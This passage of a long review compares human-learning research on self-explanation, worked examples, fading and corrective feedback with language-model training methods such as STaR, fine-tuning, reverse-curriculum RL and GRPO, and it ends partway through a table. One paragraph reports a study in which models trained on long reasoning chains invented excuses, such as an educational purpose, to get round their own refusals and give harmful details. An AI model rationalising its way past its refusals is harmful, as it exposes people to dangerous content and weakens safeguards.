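Asking a model to justify an answer mattered more than showing it the answer. When Lee and colleagues left the answer visible but told the model to derive it from scratch and reveal it only at the end, the copy trained on the resulting chains scored 90.7%. Two neutral instructions, which did not ask the model to reason towards the answer, gave scores of 93.7% and 94.3%. Seeing the answer therefore accounted for at most 1.3 of the 16.2 points.

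The score fell less in a full replication of STaR, because the model was given the answer as a hint only on problems it had failed. The chains it wrote from these hints made up 45.8% of the training set. The score was 95.2% when the failed problems were left out and 91.2% when these chains were added.

The harm seems to be limited to tasks where a model has to work towards an answer. In programming, where the model saw a reference solution and every chain it kept led to code that passed the tests, the share of new problems solved fell by about 9 percentage points. On two sets of multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and science, answer-conditioned training made no reliable difference. This helps reconcile the result with earlier ones, in which the hints improved STaR on multiple-choice questions, and explanations from a model that had seen the answers helped Wadhwa and colleagues'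 small models with commonsense questions. To answer a question with five options, a model may mostly need to know what makes one of them right.

### What the child keeps and what the model copies

The children Siegler studied and the Qwen model both explained a correct answer they had been given. The children improved but the model got worse, probably mainly because of differences in what happens to the explanation afterwards.

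Fine-tuning makes each token of the explanation more probable given the tokens before it. Suppose a model is told that a £65 order with a battery has a £4 charge and is asked to explain why. It might write: "The charge should be £4. The total is over £50, but there is a battery, so the exception applies." This is all true, but the training prompt contains only the order, not the charge, so the model learns to state a charge before checking for a battery. On a new order, it will again state a charge without any basis, and the rest of its explanation will tend to justify that charge.

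Lee and colleagues put this in terms of probability. For a problem *q* with the answer *a*, the model writes an answer-conditioned chain *c* by sampling from the first of these distributions, but has to solve new problems by sampling from the second:

$$P(c \mid q, a) \qquad\qquad P(c \mid q)$$

Fine-tuning pushes the second distribution towards the first. But some features of the first, such as an early, confident answer, make sense only for a writer who knows *a*.

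A child's explanation doesn't shape what the child does next in the same way. A five-year-old who says "you only moved them apart" can remember that idea but forget the sentence and the fact that the answer came first. Nothing trains the child to begin the next problem by stating an answer. The quality of the explanation also matters less for a child. According to McEldoon and colleagues, the important thing is that learners try to make sense of the material, and their explanations are often incomplete or wrong.

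The two requests also differed. Asking children how the experimenter knew the answer directs them to the evidence needed to find it. This is closer to the instruction to derive the answer from scratch, which did much less harm than the request to arrive at a given answer. An experiment that asked children to justify an answer, instead of asking how somebody could have known it, would show how much of the contrast comes from the wording.

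People and models also differ in how their mistakes are noticed. Han, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, treat chains of thought as a counterpart of self-explanation. They note, however, that a model's reasoning is produced and monitored by the same system, whereas perception and other people continually check human thinking. For example, the next sentence of the textbook corrected the student who was wrong about the lungs. In STaR, a program checks only the final answer, so a chain that the model writes after being given the answer will nearly always pass.

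People sometimes copy a route too. Students can memorise the steps of a solution without understanding them, and Chi and colleagues found that their weaker students relied heavily on the examples when solving problems. Models can also learn more than wording. In the odd-one-out experiments of Lampinen and colleagues, learning to produce explanations changed what agents attended to. But supervised fine-tuning always trains a model to reproduce the route, whether or not the model also learns the idea behind it.

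A fairer test of whether Siegler's finding carries over would not change the model's weights. The model could read several problems with their answers, explain each answer, and then solve new problems with its explanations still in the input. It could use the ideas in those explanations without being trained to reproduce their order. A developer could also ask the model to state the general rule it had found, then train it on solutions written with access to that rule but not to the answers.

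### Chains that make no sense

Nonsense in the chains a model trains on often does surprisingly little damage, even though the model copies its chains so closely. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues trained small models to find paths through mazes, using the step-by-step record of a search program as the chain. They then paired each maze with the record of a search through a different maze. Models trained on these irrelevant records did about as well as models trained on the correct ones, and sometimes better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Even models trained on correct records often produced invalid ones before giving a correct solution.

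*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) gives a similar result for a large language model and ordinary mathematics. Fine-tuning on long chains of reasoning that ended in wrong answers lowered accuracy by only 3.2% compared with fine-tuning on correct chains. Models in both studies thus tolerated false or irrelevant content. In the mathematics study, shuffling or deleting steps, which broke the links between them, did much more harm. Wadhwa and colleagues similarly found that explanations with their words shuffled were disastrous when they came before the answer.

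Answer-conditioned chains have the opposite fault. Their content is correct, but the answer appears before the reasoning has reached it. A check of the final answer will reject a chain with one arithmetic slip, which may be nearly harmless, and accept a chain that works backwards from the answer, which may be harmful.

Wrong explanations also did little harm to Chi's students, but probably for a different reason. Those students were trying to understand an accurate text that could correct their mistakes. A model trained on the record of a search through the wrong maze gets no correction and cannot be making sense of the maze it has been given. It more likely learns the general form of a search, or uses the extra tokens for computation that the words don't describe. The similarity is superficial if the standard is whether a method helps people and models for the same reason.

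In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models chains of correct reasoning that ended with a wrong answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters adopted the wrong answer in 63–100% of cases, a 14-billion-parameter model in 30%, and a 32-billion-parameter model in about 1%. At least in smaller models, a stated answer outweighs the reasoning around it. This may partly explain why one early line did so much harm in training, although Garcia did not train any models on these chains.

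### Tasks where thinking harms people and models

Explaining and deliberating sometimes make people worse at a task. Describing a face in words can make it harder to recognise afterwards. People who try to reason out the rules of an artificial grammar can be worse at judging whether new strings follow them than people who rely on intuition.

Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, used such findings to predict where chains of thought would harm models. They tested models with and without a chain of thought on six tasks where deliberation is known to harm people. On three of the tasks, performance was consistently much worse with a chain of thought. In the grammar task, OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons before it answers, scored 36.3 percentage points lower than GPT-4o answering directly. Models that could process images also got worse at matching faces when they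 used a chain of thought.

The third of these tasks came from Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder's work on exceptions. The models had to learn the categories of ten vehicles over repeated rounds with feedback. One feature gave the right category for eight of them, but each had a unique number plate, which let a model memorise all ten. With a chain of thought, GPT-4o needed more than four times as many rounds to get every vehicle right as it did without one. It kept returning to the feature that worked for only eight, much as people did when they had to explain.

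This is one of the closest matches between human and model findings about explanation. In both, writing explanations does harm when a broad pattern has exceptions, plausibly because it favours whatever general pattern is easiest to state. But these models were learning from context, so the experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning a model on its own explanations would make it overlook exceptions.

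A chain of thought had mixed effects on the other three tasks. In one, people choose between apartments described by many features, and they can choose worse after deliberating because they can't keep all the features in mind. A model has the whole list in its input, so it doesn't share this limitation. Whether a harm carries over seems to depend on its cause, so models may still be harmed by putting something into words even if they avoid harms that come from limited memory.

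The models in that study are now old, but later work found similar losses. In *The Curse of CoT* (2025), Zheng and colleagues tested 16 models on nine sets of problems that required inferring a pattern from examples in the input. The models consistently did better when they answered directly than when they reasoned first. The researchers attribute this partly to poor explicit reasoning, since models often failed to state the right pattern. They also found that the written reasoning interfered by putting more text between the examples and the answer. This second cause may not apply to people.

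Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, varied how long models reasoned and found tasks on which longer reasoning lowered accuracy. On simple counting questions padded with irrelevant details, Claude models became more distracted the longer they reasoned. When models predicted students' grades, longer reasoning could shift them from a sensible cue, such as hours of study, to features that only looked relevant. For a rule with a battery exception, a longer explanation helps only if it leads the model to check for the battery.

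## Worked examples and when to withdraw them

A supervisor can give a new clerk priced orders to study or unpriced orders to work out. Similarly, a language model's trainer can fine-tune it on finished solutions or use reinforcement learning to reward solutions it finds itself. Research on people mostly favours giving beginners worked solutions first and problems later. Research on models has tended to favour reinforcement learning over fine-tuning on solutions, but several later experiments make that less certain.

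### Studying solutions instead of solving problems

In 1985, John Sweller and Graham Cooper compared two ways of teaching algebra to school students in Australia. One group solved a series of problems. The other group got the problems in pairs, studied a solution to the first and then solved the second. This group finished sooner and later solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes. It had no clear advantage on problems with a different structure, so the experiment is better evidence about learning a procedure than about transfer. Sweller's explanation is that searching for a solution uses up a beginner's working memory.

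*A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) combined 181 results from 55 studies, which ranged from primary school to university. The average effect size was 0.48. Only about a tenth of the trials in Kraft's collection had a larger effect, although narrow tests may account for part of the size of this average. Examples helped both students learning something new and students practising it.

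Correct examples alone had larger effects than incorrect examples or a mixture of the two. The benefit was smaller when students were prompted to explain the examples to themselves. This is surprising because Bisra and colleagues found that such prompts helped people studying worked examples. Both findings could be right, since Barbieri and colleagues compared studies that used the prompts with studies that didn't, and those studies may have differed in other ways. Still, teachers have little reason to add the prompts to every example.

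### Removing the steps

Worked examples stop helping people once they know the material. In 2001, Slava Kalyuga and colleagues taught trade apprentices to write programs for electrical circuits. The apprentices learned more from worked examples at first, but after further training they learned more from solving problems. Psychologists call this expertise reversal. *Exploring the Design and Impact of Interactive Worked Examples* (Tithi, Tian and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, that experts who receive detailed guidance waste effort processing what they already know.

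Teachers can deal with this by fading, the gradual removal of steps from a solution. A clerk might begin with a complete solution for an £80 order with a battery. The next solution would stop before the charge, and the one after that would show only that the order is over £50. Eventually the clerk would get the order with no solution. In 2002, Renkl, Robert Atkinson and colleagues found that fading worked better than alternating complete examples with problems, though mainly on problems like those practised. Renkl's group later found that people learned most about the principles behind the missing steps, wherever those steps were in the solution.

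Fading can also work with prompts. In a 2003 study, Atkinson, Renkl and Merrill asked learners to identify the principle behind each step they were given, and the learners also did better on less familiar problems. The meta-analysis average evidently includes some prompts that help.

Tithi and colleagues tested a form of fading with 155 computer science students who were learning to write logical proofs. All the students solved some problems unaided. Between these, some read complete solutions, some filled in missing parts with hints, and some looked for errors and corrected them. Those who filled gaps or corrected errors did better on the final test than those who only read. Filling gaps helped students who started with little knowledge, while correcting errors helped those who started with more. Incorrect examples may therefore be useful to learners who know enough to find the mistakes,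 even if such examples are less effective on average.

### Imitation and practice in models

Supervised fine-tuning on solutions is the closest equivalent in model training to studying worked examples, and reinforcement learning is the closest to solving problems, but neither match is exact. Fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce a solution, whereas a student can read one and keep only the idea. Sweller and Cooper's students also solved every second problem themselves, while fine-tuned models often learn from solutions alone.

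Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared the two methods when a rule changed. In one task, a card game, the model had to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model followed directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right". The prompt always stated the current rule, so the model only had to read and apply it.

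The researchers took a version of Llama 3.2 that already had some fine-tuning and gave it either more fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, with equal computation. The table gives the share of card games solved and the share of individual navigation steps that were correct, both under the changed rule.

| Task | Starting model | More fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
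| Cards shown in an image | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation from images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Fine-tuning did worse than no further training in every case. On all four tasks, the gains from reinforcement learning were smaller than the losses from fine-tuning, and in the text version of the card game they depended on letting the model revise its answer after a program checked it. Reinforcement learning improved performance under the new rule by 5.99 percentage points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.48 with one round.

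Reinforcement learning also needed some imitation first. Without any fine-tuning, the model wrote long, rambling answers that the program couldn't score, and every run failed. After too much fine-tuning, reinforcement learning could not restore performance under the new rule. The best order was therefore a limited period of imitation followed by practice, much as in human teaching. But the early examples taught the model to give answers in a usable format, whereas worked examples are supposed to help a student understand the method.

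### Why imitation failed, and when it didn't

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the failure and looked for its cause. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes boxes onto targets. After fine-tuning on "up", "down", "left" and "right", most models failed when the prompt told them to use numbers for the same moves.

The researchers then gave the models the new instructions but scored their answers by the old ones. Success in Sokoban was almost as high as on the original task. The models could still solve the puzzles, but they were ignoring the part of the prompt that had never changed in training. Similarly, a clerk who has processed orders under a £50 threshold for a year might keep using it after a notice raises it to £60, because they have stopped reading notices.

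Varying the instructions largely solved the problem. In each Sokoban example, four random words stood for the four moves, so a model had to use the prompt to pick the right word. Models trained this way handled new instructions and did about as well as before on the original ones. They still did poorly on harder puzzles until Lin and colleagues added reasoning to the solutions. With both changes, fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on these two tasks. But the reasoning came from a model that the team had first trained on the same tasks with reinforcement learning, so imitation worked well here partly because of that model's practice.

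The amount of training matters too. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long chains of thought. After one pass through the data, a 14-billion-parameter model had improved at mathematics but had gained little or got worse on other tasks, as earlier studies had reported. After eight passes, its performance on several of these tasks had recovered and was better than before fine-tuning, so a researcher who stopped early would have concluded that imitation doesn't generalise.

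Ren and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on the same problems, with the same number of weight updates. Fine-tuning did better on all five reasoning tests, although the two methods didn't use the same total computation. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that the number of correct solutions each method uses also differs. Fine-tuning generalised much better when they gave it as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had produced.

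The kind of solution made a large difference. The table gives results for Ren and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model after training on about 20,000 examples of each kind.

| Training material | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.8% | 37.5% |
| Long chains of thought and final solutions | 95.1% | 55.1% |
| The same final solutions without the chains | 82.4% | 40.3% |
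| Short human-written solutions of mixed quality | 74.8% | 20.4% |
| Long chains for a simple number game | 91.5% | 43.8% |

Worked examples for students usually leave out false starts, but this model gained most from reasoning chains that included them. Even chains from a simple game improved its mathematics, probably because they showed how to try something, check it and go back. Students might also benefit from seeing an expert get stuck, but the standard worked-example experiments don't test that.

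This persistence can weaken rules of conduct. After training on the long mathematical chains, Ren and colleagues' models complied with harmful requests more often. In their reasoning, the models found excuses, such as an educational purpose, and then gave the harmful details. Training on the same problems and solutions without the chains had a much smaller effect. The researchers suspect that the models had learned to look for ways round obstacles and treated their own refusal as one.

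### Partial solutions for models

*Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Xi et al., 2024) describes a form of fading in reinforcement learning. The researchers gave a model most of a correct solution and rewarded it for finishing the rest correctly. They then moved the starting point back, step by step, until the model had to solve the whole problem. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the method beat ordinary reinforcement learning by an average of 4.1 points on eight reasoning tasks.

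Amani and colleagues (2025), in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, adjusted the help for each problem separately. They showed the model less of a solution when it had been succeeding and more when it had been failing, roughly as a good tutor does.

The schedule resembles human fading, but it probably helps for a different reason. A model that has to solve a hard problem from the beginning may never get a reward to learn from. Starting near the end makes success likely enough for training to work. A student who can't finish a problem can still learn from a teacher's explanation of what went wrong.

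Renkl's participants learned most about the steps they had to fill in. The same may be true of language models, because reinforcement learning directly trains a model only on the part it writes. To test this, an experimenter could remove different steps for different models and see whether each model improves most on the steps it had to supply. Supplying a middle step is awkward for a language model, however, because it normally writes from beginning to end.

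### Expertise reversal in models

In expertise reversal, the same change in guidance helps weaker learners but stops helping, or harms, stronger ones. Two findings about models look similar but don't show this pattern. Solutions from strong models can harm weak ones, and strong models can do worse with examples in the prompt.

The evidence on strong solutions suggests the opposite. Ren and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen3 on identical long solutions. The largest model (14 billion parameters) improved on a wide range of tasks. The smallest (1.7 billion) gained very little or got worse, even at mathematics, and kept writing very long answers. The researchers think it copied the length of the solutions without learning the methods. Yuetai Li and colleagues similarly found that models with up to 3 billion parameters often learned more from shorter chains of reasoning or from less powerful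 teacher models (*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, 2025).

Among people, full guidance helps beginners most, but here the weakest model benefited least. The material may partly explain the difference, since a long chain of thought is more like an expert's rough notes than a textbook solution, and a human beginner might also learn little from rough notes. These results support matching solutions to the learner, but that is a broader principle than expertise reversal.

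Examples in the prompt offer a closer parallel to the human finding. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that adding examples consistently lowered the performance of its reasoning model R1, and it advised users to describe the problem directly. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that strong recent models no longer did better at mathematics when given worked examples than when simply asked to reason. The examples mainly affected the format of the answers.

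This points in the same direction as the human finding, because examples had helped earlier and weaker models. But the psychologists took the examples away before testing people, to find out what they had learned. In these model experiments, the examples were still in the input and the weights didn't change. DeepSeek had also trained R1 largely on problems without examples, so a prompt with examples may simply have been unfamiliar, whereas an expert's difficulty with a worked solution is that it is redundant. Training a strong model on prompts both with and without examples would help separate the two explanations, because the examples should then no longer be unfamiliar.

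Lee and colleagues found that answer-conditioned chains helped a weaker model slightly and harmed a stronger one. This isn't another reversal, because chains written without the answer were better for both models. The best choice of training material didn't depend on ability.

None of these findings amounts to expertise reversal. To test for it directly, an experimenter could make two copies of a model at several points in its training, give one more solutions and the other more practice, and compare them on new problems. If expertise reversal occurs, the copy given more solutions should do better early in training, and the copy given more practice should do better later.

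### Equal scores on practised questions

Worked solutions can also enter training indirectly, as help for the model while it writes its own training material. Xu (2026), in *A Cost That Practice Accuracy Hides*, tested this with two invented rules about a fictional battery. One rule describes how a voltage changes over time. The other says that the battery's usable charge falls as the current rises:

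$$Q_{\text{use}} = Q_{\text{nom}}\left(1 - k\sqrt{I/I_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

$Q_{\text{nom}}$ is the battery's stated capacity in ampere-hours (Ah), *I* is the current, and *k* and $I_{\text{ref}}$ are constants given in the question. In the usual simple model of a battery, capacity doesn't depend on current, so a learner has to set aside a familiar rule.

Xu gave a 2-billion-parameter model 128 practice questions, each requiring a single use of one rule. In one condition, the model wrote its solutions with a sheet of rules in its input. In the other, it also saw a worked solution to the question. An automated judge kept the responses with correct final answers. Xu then removed the sheet and the worked solutions and fine-tuned copies of the model, each on the kept responses from one condition.

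The test included questions with two stages, which never appeared among the practice questions. In one of them, a battery has a capacity of 20 Ah, with $k = 1/6$ and $I_{\text{ref}} = 4$ A, and starts 70% full. It supplies 9 A for 2,100 seconds and then 16 A for 900 seconds. In the first stage, the usable charge is

$$20\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{6}\sqrt{9/4}\right) = 15 \text{ Ah}$$

The battery supplies 9 × 2,100 ÷ 3,600 = 5.25 Ah, which is 35% of 15. The current then rises, so the model has to work out the usable charge again:

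$$20\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{6}\sqrt{16/4}\right) = 13.33 \text{ Ah}$$

The second stage uses 16 × 900 ÷ 3,600 = 4 Ah, or 30% of 13.33 Ah. The battery ends 70 − 35 − 30 = 5% full. Forgetting to recalculate the usable charge would give 8.3%, and using the familiar rule would give 23.75%.

That question comes from a test that reused the kinds of values in the training questions. Xu also wrote a test with new values, to check whether the models had memorised results for the old ones. The table gives the scores after six or ten passes through the training data. The last two rows come from a repeat that used newly written training solutions and the test with the old kinds of values.

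| Test | Rules only, six passes | Rules and worked solution, six passes | Rules and worked solution, ten passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New values, rule used once | 87.5% | 87.5% | Not tested |
| New values, rule used twice | 58.3% | 23.6% | Not tested |
| Familiar values, rule used once | 86.1% | 83.3% | 85.4% |
| Familiar values, rule used twice | 59.0% | 34.7% | 42.7% |
| Repeat, rule used once | 87.5% | 79.2% | 89.6% |
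| Repeat, rule used twice | 45.8% | 31.2% | 39.6% |

A developer who tested only the practised use of a rule with new values would have seen no difference. The worked solutions would have looked like the better choice, because they made the training responses about 42% cheaper to generate. But the resulting models were worse at using a rule twice, and they used 2.6 times as many tokens per correct answer on those problems.

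Xu uses a simplified learner with two ways of answering to show how equal scores could hide a difference between learners. One way applies the rule generally, and the other works only on questions like those in training. If they contribute *u* and *v*, the learner's score on practised questions is *u* + *v*, but its score on two-stage questions depends only on *u*. In an invented example, one learner has *u* = 0.7 and *v* = 0.2, and another has *u* = 0.3 and *v* = 0.6. Both score 0.9 on practised questions.

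The simplified learner also predicts that extra training won't remove the gap, but the evidence for this is mixed. The responses written with worked solutions were shorter, so six passes gave the models trained on them less text to learn from. Ten passes roughly made up the difference. The gap on two-stage questions then fell from 24.3 to 16.3 points in the original experiment and from 14.6 to 6.2 points in the repeat, where the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from zero. At least part of the gap came from the difference in the amount of training, and it is uncertain how much remains without it.

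The results also come from one model and one invented subject, with only two or three training runs in each condition. Xu did not compare the conditions on a larger model because that model had transferred the rules too weakly in an earlier test. Even the better models often failed. On questions with two currents, about two-fifths of answers in both conditions used the familiar rule of constant capacity.

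### Help that isn't there later

The training responses suggest some possible causes. When the model could see a worked solution, it usually mentioned it, and in over 40% of responses it noted that one of its results matched. It also used words such as "wait" and "maybe" less and checked itself less. After training, the models still referred to a solution or a sheet in more than three-quarters of their answers, although neither was there. Xu couldn't tell which of these differences mattered, or whether they merely accompanied the shorter length. A further test, in which the model saw only the final answer, was inconclusive.

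An earlier experiment that Xu describes had a similar result. Jeonghye Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 800 correct responses written either with or without access to a full solution. Access to the solution shortened the responses from about 12,000 tokens to 2,000, and training on the shorter ones lowered scores on every mathematics test the team reported. They attribute the lower scores to the loss of expressions of uncertainty, which a model has little use for when it is given the solution.

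Lee and colleagues found that seeing an answer did almost no harm, as long as nobody asked the model to argue towards it. Xu's instructions were also neutral, but Xu's model saw the whole method, and the clearest losses appeared on uses of the method that the practice questions had not asked for. Lee and colleagues tested their model on ordinary mathematics problems like those in training, so they could have missed such a loss.

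These experiments concern the help available to whoever wrote the solutions. They are not evidence against worked examples, because every model learned from complete solutions. The closest human case is a student who does homework with the answers open and later studies from it for an exam. The homework may be entirely correct but leave out checks the student will need.

Xu also tried leaving the rule sheet in the input during training. These models answered none of the practised questions correctly once the sheet was removed. Results from Russin and colleagues' networks suggest a reason. When information in the input already produces the right output, training likely changes the weights little. People can learn something from practising with a rule sheet in front of them, so withdrawing help may matter even more in fine-tuning than in human teaching.

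### When a worked answer helped

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found a case where a worked answer improved learning. They wanted to teach a 7-billion-parameter model about natural disasters that happened after its original training. Their method uses the model as both student and teacher. The student gets only a question and writes a response. The teacher is a copy that also gets the relevant article and a worked answer. Training moves the student's probabilities for each token in its own response towards the teacher's.

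The student later got 89% of questions fully right when the teacher had seen both the article and the worked answer, and 75% when the teacher had seen only the article. The article already contained the facts, so the worked answer must have improved the teaching in some other way, perhaps by showing which facts the question called for.

This doesn't contradict Xu's result, because the experiments differ in two ways. Shenfeld and colleagues taught facts, which need less working out than calculating the charge left in a battery after two stages. Their student model also practised on its own attempts, so it met the situations it would face without help, whereas Xu's models imitated responses that had relied on a solution. In a separate test on using software tools, Shenfeld and colleagues found that imitating the teacher's responses worked less well than learning from the student's own.

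The student still sometimes began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text", although it had no text. The researchers suppressed this by leaving the first few tokens of each response out of the loss.

The extra guidance in their method was again most useful to stronger learners. On science questions, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with the method than with ordinary fine-tuning, while a 7-billion-parameter model did 4 points better and a 14-billion-parameter model 7 points better. The smallest model was too poor at learning from the examples in its input to be a good teacher.

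The 89% and 75% scores are for questions like those used in training, the same kind of test on which Xu's two conditions tied. The full method also scored 98% on indirect questions, such as which countries had needed international aid in 2025. But Shenfeld and colleagues did not report how a student taught from the article alone scored on them, so it is unknown whether the worked answer helped there too.

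## Corrective feedback

A learner who works without seeing a solution will make mistakes, and a teacher has to decide how to respond. When the clerk waives the charge on an £80 order with a battery, the supervisor could say that the answer is wrong, give the correct charge of £4, or explain that the charge always applies to orders with batteries. Research on people mostly favours the explanation. Reinforcement learning usually gives a model only the first kind of feedback, as a number, yet developers rely on it heavily.

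### How often feedback makes people worse

*The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 comparisons between people who received feedback and people who didn't. Feedback improved performance on average, with an effect size of 0.41, but lowered it in more than a third of the comparisons. Neither chance differences between samples nor whether the feedback was positive or negative could explain this.

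Two years later, Kluger and DeNisi, in *Feedback Interventions*, attributed much of the harm to where feedback directs attention. Feedback about an order makes the clerk look at the order again, while praise or harsh criticism makes the clerk think about themselves, which uses mental capacity the task needs. Praise and harsh criticism both had weaker effects than feedback without such personal cues. Feedback also helped more when the task was simple or familiar, so the people who most need it may gain least from the usual kinds. A training score can't embarrass a model, so harm from this cause should not carry over to language models.

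The most thorough later analysis, *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020), covers only education. It combined 994 effects from 435 studies, and 17% of the effects were negative. The average effect was 0.48, excluding 35 extreme results. The share of negative effects was smaller than in Kluger and DeNisi's analysis, perhaps partly because theirs included studies from other settings.

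The kind of feedback made a large difference. *Effects of feedback in a computer-based learning environment on students’ learning outcomes* pools 40 studies and separates feedback that only says whether an answer is right from feedback that gives the correct answer. The table includes its figures.

| Meta-analysis | What the learner received | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wisniewski and colleagues | Reward or punishment | 0.24 |
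| Wisniewski and colleagues | Correction, such as a verdict and the right answer | 0.46 |
| Wisniewski and colleagues | Correction with further guidance on how to work | 0.99 |
| Computer-based feedback | Verdict only | 0.05 |
| Computer-based feedback | Correct answer | 0.32 |
| Computer-based feedback | Explanation or similar detail | 0.49 |

The order of these results is more reliable than their size. Wisniewski and colleagues classified studies from their abstracts, and the figure of 0.99 comes from only 42 effects. The average effect in their data was also 0.63 for studies that compared learners before and after feedback, but 0.42 for studies with a control group. The evidence on bare verdicts conflicts somewhat. In *A meta-analysis of the effects of context, content, and task factors*, Brummer, de Boer and colleagues (2024) looked at 116 uses of digital feedback and found that even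 simple feedback, such as a verdict, was better than none.

More detailed feedback does not always help. In a randomised trial in a biology class of 1,002 students, neither AI-written feedback nor directions to the right part of the textbook did significantly better than only telling students whether their answer was correct. The students had to explain each answer when they submitted it, which may have already given them some of the benefit. Learners can also ignore an explanation. Secondary school students who had just seen whether they were correct, or had seen the right answer, were less likely to open the explanation than students who had seen neither, perhaps because they thought they already knew what they needed.

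### Explanations and new questions

How much an explanation helps can depend on which questions people are asked later. Butler, Godbole and Marsh (*Explanation feedback is better than correct answer feedback for promoting transfer*, 2012) had people read passages and answer short questions about the concepts in them. After each question, they saw the correct answer, an explanation of it, or nothing. Two days later they took a test that mixed the old questions with new ones.

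People who had seen only the correct answer did as well on the old questions as those who had seen an explanation. Those who had seen explanations did better on the new questions, which Sieck (2021) describes in *Giving Effective Feedback to Foster Understanding* as requiring people to draw inferences. A second experiment gave the same result. Earlier research had found little benefit in adding anything to the correct answer, but most of those studies had only repeated the original questions. Testing on practised questions also hid a difference between Xu's models.

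Telling people the correct answer can fix their response without fixing the misunderstanding behind it. In *When Pretesting Fails to Enhance Learning*, Hausman and Rhodes (2018) asked people conceptual questions before they studied the material. The participants often repeated their mistakes on the final test. Showing them the correct answers, or only whether they were right, raised their scores on repeated questions, but the researchers think the participants had probably just memorised the responses. Likewise, a clerk who is told only "£4" could get the same £80 order right next week and still waive the charge on the next order with a battery.

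### Correcting a grammatical rule

Correcting grammar is a particularly clear case of correcting a rule, because one error can reveal a gap that affects many other sentences. Suppose a learner of English says, "Yesterday she walk home." The teacher might reply, "Yes, she walked home." This is a recast, which restates the sentence correctly and lets the conversation continue. The teacher might instead say that the verb needs the past tense. Linguists call this metalinguistic feedback because it is about the language itself.

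*Implicit and Explicit Corrective Feedback and the Acquisition of L2 Grammar* (Ellis, Loewen and Erlam, 2006) compared implicit and explicit feedback on the past tense ending "-ed". Lower-intermediate learners of English did two speaking tasks. After past tense errors, one group received recasts (implicit feedback), another received metalinguistic explanations (explicit feedback), and a control group received neither. All three groups took tests the next day and two weeks later.

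At two weeks, the learners who had heard the explanations were clearly better at judging whether sentences were grammatical. They also did better on an oral imitation test, which required them to repeat statements in correct English. That test leaves little time to recall a rule and apply it deliberately, so naming the rule had apparently improved the learners' ordinary use of it. But the study had only 34 learners, who practised one rule for about an hour.

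A learner may not notice a recast, since "Yes, she walked home" could just be agreement about where she went. In 1997, Roy Lyster and Leila Ranta reported that recasts were the most common kind of feedback in the French immersion classes they studied, and the least likely to get students to respond to the correction. But some recasts are hard to miss, such as when a teacher repeats only "walked", with heavy stress.

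Explicit correction isn't always more effective. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Shaofeng Li found that the benefits of implicit feedback, such as recasts, held up better over time than those of explicit feedback. This conflicts with the two-week result of Ellis and colleagues, which came from a single small experiment and can't outweigh the meta-analysis. Their experiment does still show that a learner can receive the right form repeatedly without working out what was wrong with the old one.

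Fine-tuning a model on the corrected sentence is the closest equivalent to a recast. If "walked" counts toward the loss, training will make it more probable, so the correction will affect the model, whereas a person might overlook it. The model could still generalize incorrectly, because "Yesterday she walked home" is compatible with a rule about the past, a rule about the word "yesterday", or no rule at all. A metalinguistic comment would distinguish between these possibilities.

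### What a score tells a model

Reinforcement learning often provides even less than a recast. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, has the model attempt the same question several times and compares the scores. Each attempt *i* has a reward $r_i$, and the method converts it into an advantage $A_i$, which sets the direction and strength of the training:

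$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose that a model makes eight attempts at the £80 order with a battery, and a program gives 1 for a correct charge and 0 for a wrong one. Two attempts are correct. The mean reward is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(1-0.25)^2 + 6(0-0.25)^2}{8}} = \sqrt{0.1875} \approx 0.433$$

The advantages are therefore

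$$A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1-0.25}{0.433} \approx +1.73 \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{0-0.25}{0.433} \approx -0.58$$

Training makes the tokens in the two correct attempts more probable and those in the six wrong attempts less probable. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If a wrong attempt begins by noting that £80 is over £50, training discourages that true statement as much as the failure to mention the battery. If a correct attempt reaches £4 by assuming that every order pays, training encourages that false assumption with an advantage of +1.73.

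If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so all eight advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards on that question. (Programs usually add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) Eight successes also produce zero advantages, but that matters less because the model can already answer the question.

Groups in which every attempt fails are common when a question is hard. The chance depends on how often a single attempt succeeds:

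| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that all eight fail |
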